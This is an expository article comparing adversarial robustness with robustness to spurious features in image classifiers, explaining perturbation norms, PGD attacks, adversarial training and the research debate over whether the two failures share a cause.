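# Adversarial robustness and robustness to natural spurious features in image classifiers

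## Adversarial perturbations, spurious features and what each kind of robustness asks

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "ship" or "horse". Most are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Developers set those parameters by training the network on labelled photographs, and standard training tries to minimize the average error on them. A network trained this way can label new photographs of the same kind accurately and still mislabel pictures that a person would label easily.

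An image classifier can fail because an attacker has altered a picture by a tiny, deliberately chosen amount so that the label changes. Resistance to such alterations is called adversarial robustness. A classifier can also fail on an unaltered picture because it depends on something that usually accompanies the object, such as the water behind a ship, and the picture lacks it. Several communities study this dependence under different names. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals. Delzer and Bender complain that researchers mostly cite work from their own community. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri,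 Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) points out that research on attacks and research on accompanying cues have also been largely separate. Researchers disagree about whether the two failures share a cause and whether fixing one helps or harms the other.

### One ship, two failures

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a ship at sea. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to such an image that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. Let x be the image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, f(x) the label that the classifier returns, and l the chosen wrong label. They wanted the change r of smallest length such that f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. They called the resulting images "adversarial examples". The definition has changed little since then. *Most Convolutional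 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that is very close to a real one and receives a different, incorrect label.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) note that an image collection may often show ships on water but rarely in dry dock. They examined an older type of classifier than today's networks, using heatmaps that show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. For the class "boat", the heatmaps highlighted the water at the bottom of the picture. When they gave the classifier a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane".

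Every pixel in the attacked photograph may differ from the original by an amount too small to see, while the shipwreck photograph has completely different surroundings. Comparing these changes requires a way to measure their size.

### Budgets, attacks and adversarial training

Imagine a picture with only three pixels, and a change that adds 2 grey levels to one pixel, subtracts 1 from the next and adds 2 to the last. Three measures of its size, called norms, are in common use:

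- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length: √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 2.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation, and the choice of norm determines how the attacker can distribute the change across pixels. An ℓ∞ budget of 2 lets the attacker change all three pixels by 2, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Under an ℓ1 budget of 2, changing one pixel by 2 leaves no room to change the others. An ℓ2 budget is also shared among the pixels, but less strictly. A budget of 3 allows a change of 3 in one pixel or about 1.7 in each of the three.

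The same budget number describes attacks of very different sizes in different norms. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) makes ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets comparable by setting the ℓ2 budget to √d times the ℓ∞ budget, where d is the number of values in the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 (two grey levels) then corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of about 3.

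A full statement of what the attacker may change, and of what the attacker knows, is a threat model. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can use its gradients, which give the direction in which to move each pixel so as to increase the loss. The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a number that grows as the network with parameters θ does worse on image x with true label y. The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of their training method. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

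1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keep all values within the valid pixel range.
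5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

Suppose the three pixels have values 120, 64 and 200, the budget is 2 and the step is 1. A random start might shift them by +1, −2 and 0. If the gradient is positive for the outer pixels and negative for the middle one, the step changes the shifts to +2, −3 and +1, and the projection turns the −3 back into −2. Another round with the same signs gives +2, −2 and +2, with every pixel at its limit. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the budget. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes just one step the size of the whole budget from the original image.

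PGD searches for a perturbation that changes the label, but it may fail to find one that exists. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget, is therefore an upper limit on the share it would label correctly under every permitted change. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. With E for the average over images and their labels, and S for the set of permitted perturbations, the two objectives are:

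Standard training: min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Adversarial training: min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, while the developer solves the outer minimization. In practice the developer takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current network, updates the parameters on the perturbed images and repeats with the next batch. Mądry and colleagues stress that if the loss is small for every perturbation in S, no permitted attack works, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee covers only perturbations in S. A patch of sea and a patch of concrete can easily differ by 50 grey levels, so replacing the water under a ship with a quayside lies far outside a budget of 2.

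### What makes a feature spurious

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it. Its examples of spurious features include fingers for the class "band aid" and green pasture for cows. By this definition, a ship's hull is a core feature and the sea is a spurious one.

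In an older definition from statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how machine-learning researchers use the word and found that very few rely on causal definitions. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails to carry over to new data, because a human would not use it, or because it does harm. A correlation can be open to one of these objections but not another. Water appears with ships in nearly every photograph, so a classifier that uses it will carry over to most new data, even though the water is not part of the ship. Singla and Feizi's definition is based on relevance, which depends on the task. If the labels were "harbour" and "car park", the water would be a core feature. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual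 Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, let the analyst judge which dependencies count as spurious for each application.

### Three requirements

"Robust" can mean at least three different things for a classifier, and much of the disagreement in this field depends on which of them a test measures. In the table, m is a mask that equals 1 on irrelevant pixels and 0 on the object, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and z is any other content for the irrelevant region. The letter a stands for the accompanying attribute, here "water" or "land".

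| | Condition | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε | A norm p and a budget ε |
| Invariance to the irrelevant region | f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ z) = f(x) for every z | A mask for each image |
| Group robustness | Accuracy on images with label y and attribute a is the same for every a | Group labels, or data in which the attribute varies |

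A classifier that labels every image a ship would perfectly meet the conditions in the top two rows, so in practice researchers require the prediction to be correct as well as constant.

Adversarial robustness concerns small changes anywhere in the image, while invariance to the irrelevant region concerns changes of any size outside the object. The replacement content still needs a limit, since adding a large aeroplane to the background changes the correct label. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, use a bounded version in which the attacker may alter only pixels masked as irrelevant, each by at most κ. A small κ allows only the changes that both conditions cover, and a κ as wide as the pixel range allows any content in the masked region. Veitch and colleagues give a more general condition that needs no pixel region. If X(z) is the image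 that would have resulted had some irrelevant factor taken the value z, with all else fixed, then the prediction must satisfy f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two values of the factor. This condition can also express invariance to lighting or the photographer's viewpoint, which a mask cannot mark out.

Group robustness concerns populations of images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form one group for each combination of label and attribute, such as ships on water, ships on land, cars on land and cars by water. Suppose that a test set has 950 ships on water, of which a classifier labels 98 per cent correctly, and 50 ships on land, of which it labels 40 per cent correctly. Its average accuracy on ships is 95.1 per cent, which gives almost no sign that it mislabels most ships on land. Equal accuracy across groups would be a poor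 goal on its own, because a classifier that guesses at random achieves it. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is 40 per cent here, and Sagawa and colleagues train networks to minimise the loss on the group where it is highest.

Adversarial robustness guarantees none of this, since no small perturbation turns sea into land. A classifier that ignores backgrounds can still be vulnerable to attacks, because the attacker can perturb the ship. The other two conditions are partly linked. Veitch and colleagues prove that, when the label and the irrelevant factor together produce the image, a classifier with their invariance must have the same distribution of predictions for every value of the factor among images with the same label. Equal group accuracy follows. The proof assumes that the ships in both groups are otherwise alike. If most ships on land are wrecks, they may be harder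 to recognise for reasons unrelated to the background. Equal group accuracy does not imply invariance, because a classifier could mislabel a tenth of the ships in each group and still change its answer for particular ships whenever their background changes.

The kinds of information in the last column of the table take very different amounts of work to obtain. A perturbation budget is easy to write down, but choosing one means assuming which changes leave a picture looking the same, and Mądry and colleagues themselves call for better notions of perceptual similarity than the ℓ∞ norm. Drawing masks by hand for a large collection is often impractical, as Heo and colleagues concede, unless the irrelevant cue is easy to recognise automatically. Singla and Feizi reduced the work by asking crowd workers to judge 1,160 internal units of a network, each from five example images, and then using the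 units' activation maps as masks on 52,521 images. Group labels require somebody to name the spurious attribute beforehand and record it for each image, and Delzer and Bender observe that such annotations are rarely available in practice. Collecting photographs of ships in docks, on trailers and on beaches can replace labels in training, but computing worst-group accuracy still requires knowing each image's group.

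### Non-robust and spurious are different properties

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a non-robust feature as a pattern that helps to predict the label but whose correlation with the label an attacker can reverse within the perturbation budget. The definition depends on how large a change is needed to reverse the correlation, and not on what the feature belongs to, such as the object or the background, which determines whether it is spurious. A feature can therefore be spurious, non-robust, both or neither.

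| | Robust: survives perturbations within the budget | Non-robust: reversible within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Core: part of the object** | The outline of a ship's hull; the body shape of a dog | Fine, low-contrast fur texture on an animal |
| **Spurious: accompanies the object** | A large green field behind a cow; open sea around a ship | Faint grain in the grass or the water; traces of image compression typical of one source |

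Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the attacker's budget. Fur texture that survives a change of one grey level may not survive eight, and no feature is robust to a large enough budget. The area a feature covers is a poor guide to its robustness. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a small copyright tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures in one well-known collection. The tag is spurious, yet an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of two grey levels could not erase its high-contrast lettering. Many other features are both robust and spurious. Singla and Feizi took their units from an adversarially trained network, and the workers judged 160 of the 1,160 to respond mainly to the background or to separate objects.

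Some adversarial examples may not fit any cell of the table. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit a weakness specific to one set of network weights, without adding or removing any pattern that predicts labels in the data. Ilyas and colleagues also allow that such perturbations may exist. A successful attack therefore does not prove that the network was using a non-robust feature, let alone a spurious one.

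### Natural shifts and synthetic corruptions

Both failures are cases of distribution shift, meaning that the test images differ systematically from the training images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if somebody has modified existing images to test robustness. A photograph of a ship in real fog belongs to a natural shift, whereas a sunny photograph of the ship with fog added by software belongs to a synthetic one. Every adversarial example also belongs to a synthetic shift.

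Within the synthetic group, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) separates corruptions from attacks. Its benchmark has 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. The paper defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier, whereas adversarial robustness is accuracy under the small perturbation that most damages that classifier's performance. Random noise of a given size is therefore a much weaker test than an attack of the same size.

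Tests for spurious features can use synthetic or natural shifts. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. Waterbirds and the altered versions of ImageNet-9 in *Noise or Signal* (2020) are synthetic by Taori and colleagues' definition, although the background cue they change is also present in ordinary photographs. Natural shifts often change several things at once, such as viewpoint, lighting and the kinds of object shown. A classifier that loses accuracy on a natural shift may have relied on a spurious feature, or the objects may just have been harder to recognise.

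## The view that both failures come from features people would not use

Standard training rewards a classifier for accuracy on photographs like those in its training set. Any pattern that predicts the label helps, whether it is the outline of a ship's hull, the sea around it or a texture too faint for people to see. Ilyas and colleagues base their account of adversarial examples on this point, arguing that training does not favor ears and a tail over other patterns that predict "dog" equally well. Both failures then seem to come from the classifier using predictive patterns that people would not. People cannot see the faint patterns that an attacker changes, and they do not treat water as part of what makes something a ship. Other researchers go further and attribute adversarial vulnerability to spurious correlations.

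### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a single number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With E and S as in the objective for adversarial training:

- A feature is useful if E[ y f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- It is robustly useful if E[ min over δ in S of y f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
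- It is useful but non-robust if it is useful and its average under attack is below zero.

Suppose y f(x) averages 0.3 for some feature, and the attacker can always lower it by 0.5. Under attack the average is −0.2, so the feature points, on average, to the wrong class. A feature that averages 0.8 and that the attacker can lower by only 0.1 remains useful.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out this loss for linear features, which multiply each pixel value by a fixed weight and add up the results. If a is the list of weights and σ is the standard deviation of the sum over the data, then:

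usefulness under attack = E[ y f(x) ] − ε‖a‖* / σ

For an ℓ2 budget, ‖a‖* is the Euclidean length of a. The subtracted term is large for patterns that vary little across natural images, because even a small push along such a pattern is large compared with its normal variation.

Goh also found a gap in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, even though the attacker never changes the part that predicts the label. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that the definition allows this, but reply that their experiments rule it out as an explanation of their results.

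### Removing features from the training images

Nobody can list the features of a large network and delete the unwanted ones, so Ilyas and colleagues edited the training images instead. One of their collections was CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes. To keep only the robust features, they did the following:

1. Train a network adversarially, here with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
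2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
3. Adjust the pixels of that other image until the network's last internal layer responds to it almost as it responds to x.
4. Save the result with the label of x.

The random starting image still contains features that the adversarially trained network does not use, but these no longer predict the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a "non-robust" set in the same way, using a network with standard training. They then trained new networks on each set and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

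| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Although the network trained on the robust set was never attacked during training, it was 48 per cent accurate under attacks at the smaller budget, compared with 4 per cent for the ordinary network. Adversarial vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training images. At the larger budget, however, training on the edited images gave less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training gave.

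Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the construction in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and tested it with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. At the same ℓ2 budget of 0.5, they measured 18.93 per cent robust accuracy, close to the original result. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, one network's robust accuracy was only 12.37 per cent. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability may not come from the data alone.

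### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The robust set shows what happens without non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own. They took each training image, chose a target class, perturbed the image until a standard network assigned it to that class, and saved it with the target class as its label. The ℓ2 budget was again 0.5, which is about 2.3 grey levels per value if the change is spread evenly. The result looks to a person like an ordinary photograph with the wrong label.

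They made one set with random target classes and another in which the target was always the next class on the list, so every ship was labelled "truck". They then tested networks trained on these sets on ordinary images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent, the networks scored 63.3 per cent after training on random labels and 43.7 per cent after training on shifted labels. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the scores were 87.9 and 64.4 per cent.

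The result for shifted labels is the stronger evidence. In that set, images of ships, for example, are labelled as trucks, so a network that learned only from what is visible would get almost every test image wrong. The network reached 43.7 per cent accuracy on the test images, so it must have learned from the faint patterns that the perturbations added, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of trucks.

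With random labels, a perturbation could also add a trace of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier limited to ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on random labels, so robust features explain some of the random-label result. After training on shifted labels it scored 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

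Ilyas and colleagues also used the shifted labels to explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. They trained five types of network on a shifted set made with ResNet-50, a common image network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the types that scored higher on ordinary test images. One would expect this if different networks learn the same fragile features.

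### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Engstrom and colleagues contrast two possible worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples exploit defects such as overfitting, and better training would remove them. In World 2, adversarial examples reverse features that predict the labels of new images. The mislabelled sets are evidence for World 2, but Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that both kinds of adversarial example exist.

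Nakkiran modified PGD to look for images that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still recognised the true class. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these images fooled the chosen network 98.6 per cent of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these images. A network trained on them scored 2.5 per cent on correctly labelled test images, compared with 23.7 per cent for ordinary PGD, so it had learned almost nothing useful from the perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases adversarial bugs.

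Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the defects will not be enough as long as some do. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of a network's vulnerability comes from features, and an explanation based on features can only account for that share.

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features should be called useful. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust sets with three methods that need no labels: matching different versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with ordinary images. They also included ordinary training with labels and took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.791 for robust features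 and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was 0.672 and 0.134. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

This finding supports the intuition that non-robust features are not what people mean by the content of a picture. But representing a large green field helps a network fill in missing patches, so a typical background would probably pass Li and colleagues' test. If so, the test separates non-robust features from the most familiar spurious ones, which weakens the case for a common source.

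### One reliable feature against many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a small mathematical model of why standard training would produce a classifier that relies on fragile features when a robust one is available. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

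If d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, each weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2 per cent of the time. Their average also has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average has the right sign 99.87 per cent of the time. The reliable feature is right only 95 per cent of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy does better with the weak ones.

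An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which changes the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The same budget is too small to change the sign of x₁, which is always +1 or −1.

| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| x₁ alone | 95% | 95% |

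No way of combining the features avoids this trade-off, because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Suppose that x₁ is +1 and the weak features point to −1. The classifier should answer −1 if there is no attacker, because x₁ is then usually wrong, but +1 if there is one, because the weak features are then usually wrong. The features look the same in both cases, so the classifier has to give the same answer. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ here. Robust accuracy can therefore be at most 19 per cent when clean accuracy is 99 per cent, and at most 76 per cent when clean accuracy is 96 per cent.

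They also prove that, for a common type of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, standard training gives more than 99 per cent clean accuracy but less than 1 per cent robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives accuracy p on both. Linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. Standard training gave weight even to weakly predictive features, while adversarial training gave no weight to those below a certain threshold.

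In the model, many individually negligible cues can outweigh one sensible cue, but x₁ need not be part of the object. If x₁ recorded water, and 95 per cent of ships were on water, the calculation would be identical, and adversarial training would produce a classifier that relies only on the water. The opposing view, that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features, starts from this possibility.

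### Spurious correlation as the cause

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) argue in *CausalAdv* that adversarial vulnerability originates in networks' excessive focus on spurious correlations, a strong form of the common-source view. They divide the causes of an image X into content C, which also determines the label Y, and style S, which covers everything else. The causal diagram is C → Y and C → X ← S.

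Content and style are independent in this diagram, but they become correlated once the image is known. Suppose that the brightness of a picture depends on the ship's paint and on the light. Across all pictures, paint and light are unrelated. In a picture of medium brightness, however, learning that the light was strong makes dark paint more likely. Style therefore carries information about the label once the image is given, and a network can learn to use it. Zhang and colleagues write the probability of a label as a sum over styles s:

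P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s)

They argue that an imperceptible perturbation can hardly change the style, so P(s | X) stays about the same and the attack must work mainly through P(Y | X, s), the association between label and style. Their defence trains the network to keep this association the same on attacked and unattacked images. They note that the defence closely resembles existing forms of adversarial training, and they report large gains in adversarial robustness on three image datasets. These tests do not measure whether the network depends less on backgrounds.

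Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, also name spurious correlation as the cause, and attribute it to confounders, hidden factors that influence both the image and the label. Because confounders are usually imperceptible, they use an instrumental variable, which affects the label only through the image and is independent of the confounders. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) postulates that features such as background, colour and camera angle may make networks vulnerable to attack.

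The causal argument has two weak points. Zhang and colleagues assume that a perturbation changes only style, because a change to the content would also change people's judgement. But a perturbation can change the fine texture of a dog's fur without anyone noticing, and the fur is part of the dog. The spurious correlation they describe also differs from the one between ships and water. It arises even if style and content are unrelated across the whole collection, so it would remain if half of all ships were photographed on land. Removing a network's dependence on water would therefore not necessarily remove this correlation.

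### From "non-robust" to "spurious"

If the same features cause both failures, a network that relies less on spurious features should be harder to attack, and a network that is harder to attack should rely less on spurious features. A weaker version of the view is only that standard training makes networks pick up both kinds of feature. Neither prediction follows from this version, because a network could stop using the water around a ship and still use a faint texture on the hull.

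Ilyas and colleagues' experiments support the weaker version. The non-robust features may lie on or off the object, and the test images come from the same collection as the training images, so any correlation between ships and water is present in both. A network could reach 43.7 per cent accuracy on shifted labels by learning traces of hull texture, of water or of both.

Both sides of the 2019 debate gave examples in which the useful pattern was a background. Nakkiran suggested that an attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Engstrom and colleagues imagined a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on such labels would learn the same association and still do better than chance on the test set. These examples make some overlap between spurious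 and non-robust features plausible, but nobody in the debate measured how large it is.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides non-robust features into two kinds. Some respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with the patterns behind robust features. Others respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to robust features. The paper argues that non-robust and robust features are connected, which would make many non-robust features easier to interpret than adversarial perturbations suggest. A fragile pattern tied to the shape of a dog's ear, for example, would be a core feature.

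### Vulnerability without spurious features

Nakkiran also built a problem with no spurious features. Each image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and is labeled by color, though a tenth of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it also fitted the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 reversed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network.

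Researchers have more recently investigated whether the cause is how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. In ordinary images few features are active at once, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many together.

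Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, a full-sized image network, but they found indirect signs that adversarially trained versions have less of it. They also reinterpret the mislabelled training sets, suggesting that the perturbations may teach a new network something useful because they contain overlapping traces of features that are useful in their own right.

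Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which every input counts as evidence for one class, and the true label is the class with the most evidence. Every feature is therefore a core feature. When the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded without changing the true label. For an attack from class j to class k, with an ℓ2 budget, the theory predicts the best perturbation:

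δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Here W maps the inputs to the internal dimensions, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Suppose the network stores "ship" as (1, 0), "truck" as (0, 1) and "frog" as (−0.6, 0.8). Adding 0.1 of frog evidence then lowers the ship score by 0.06 and raises the truck score by 0.08, although frog evidence is irrelevant to both classes. The perturbations that PGD found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

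In image classifiers, the evidence that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability is stronger when the network has fewer dimensions to work with. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They measured the correlation between the overlaps of class directions and how attacks affected classes other than the original and the target. It was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and say that it may be a secondary cause in networks with more dimensions.

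On this account, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps. Removing spurious features might still make a network harder to attack, because fewer features would share the space. But removing core features could have the same effect, so a gain in robustness would not show that spurious features had caused the vulnerability.

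## The view that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training often makes a network rely more on spurious features, the opposite of what we would expect if this reliance and adversarial vulnerability had a common cause. Researchers who added noise to parts of images had already noticed that some adversarially trained networks seemed to depend more on backgrounds, but had not explained why. Moayeri and colleagues offer an explanation based on a small mathematical model, in which a cue that only duplicates information about the object can still make a predictor harder to attack. They acknowledge that the cues they mean, such as backgrounds, may differ from the imperceptible ones that other researchers blame for adversarial vulnerability.

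### Turning the attack into a penalty on the weights

The model is a linear regression, which predicts a number Y instead of a label. One can think of Y as a score for "ship", with some features that describe the hull and others that describe the water. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features in the list X, written ⟨X, θ⟩, where θ is now the list of weights. The data follow

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W

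where the true weights θ* are zero for every spurious feature, and W is random noise with standard deviation σ_w. The features have a joint normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, so spurious features can be correlated with core ones. Anyone who knows the core features learns nothing more about Y from the spurious ones.

With squared error as the loss, θ* minimises the standard objective, and the adversarial objective is:

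L(θ) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² ]

Moayeri and colleagues first solve the inner maximisation. Let e = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ be the error on the unaltered input.

1. A perturbation δ changes the error to e − ⟨δ, θ⟩.
2. Hölder's inequality limits the size of ⟨δ, θ⟩ to ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm with subscript q is called the dual of the attack norm.
3. Some permitted perturbation reaches this limit, and the attacker can choose its sign so that it adds to the existing error.

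The maximum is therefore (|e| + ε‖θ‖_q)². For a predictor with weights 3 and 4, the dual norms work out as follows:

| Attack norm | Attacker's best move | Dual norm | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight | ℓ∞ | 4ε |
| ℓ2 | Divide the budget in proportion to the weights | ℓ2 | 5ε |
| ℓ∞ | Change every feature by ε | ℓ1 | 7ε |

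The next step is to average over the data. Expanding the square gives

L(θ) = E[e²] + 2ε‖θ‖_q E|e| + ε²‖θ‖_q²

The error e has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*) + σ_w². The average absolute value of such a variable is c₁σ, where c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80. With c₂ = 1 − c₁², or about 0.36, the loss becomes

L(θ) = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Here σ measures how badly the predictor fits ordinary data, and ‖θ‖_q measures how far an attacker can move its prediction. The loss is convex in θ, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and standard numerical methods can find the best weights.

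The proof builds on *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020), which studied ℓ2 attacks on uncorrelated features. In that setting, the best weights under attack are the true weights multiplied by a number below one, so features with a true weight of zero still get zero weight. Spurious features can gain weight only if they are correlated with core features.

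### A spurious feature that copies the core feature

Suppose a core feature X₁ has variance 1, and Y equals X₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A spurious feature X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. Weights (1, 0) use only the core feature, while weights (½, ½) use both equally. Both give the same predictions on ordinary data, so σ is 0.1 for each, and their losses under attack differ only because of the penalised norm.

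| Attack norm | Norm for (1, 0) | Norm for (½, ½) | Loss for (1, 0), ε = 0.5 | Loss for (½, ½), ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Using the copy reduces the loss under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but makes no difference under ℓ∞ attacks. A spurious feature with a larger scale does help under ℓ∞ attacks. If X₂ = 3X₁, a weight of only ⅓ on X₂ gives the same predictions, so weights (0, ⅓) reduce the ℓ∞ penalty from 1 to ⅓ and the loss from 0.34 to 0.06. The attacker can still change X₂ by only 0.5, which is much smaller relative to the feature's normal variation. A large contrast between sea and land is an example of such a feature.

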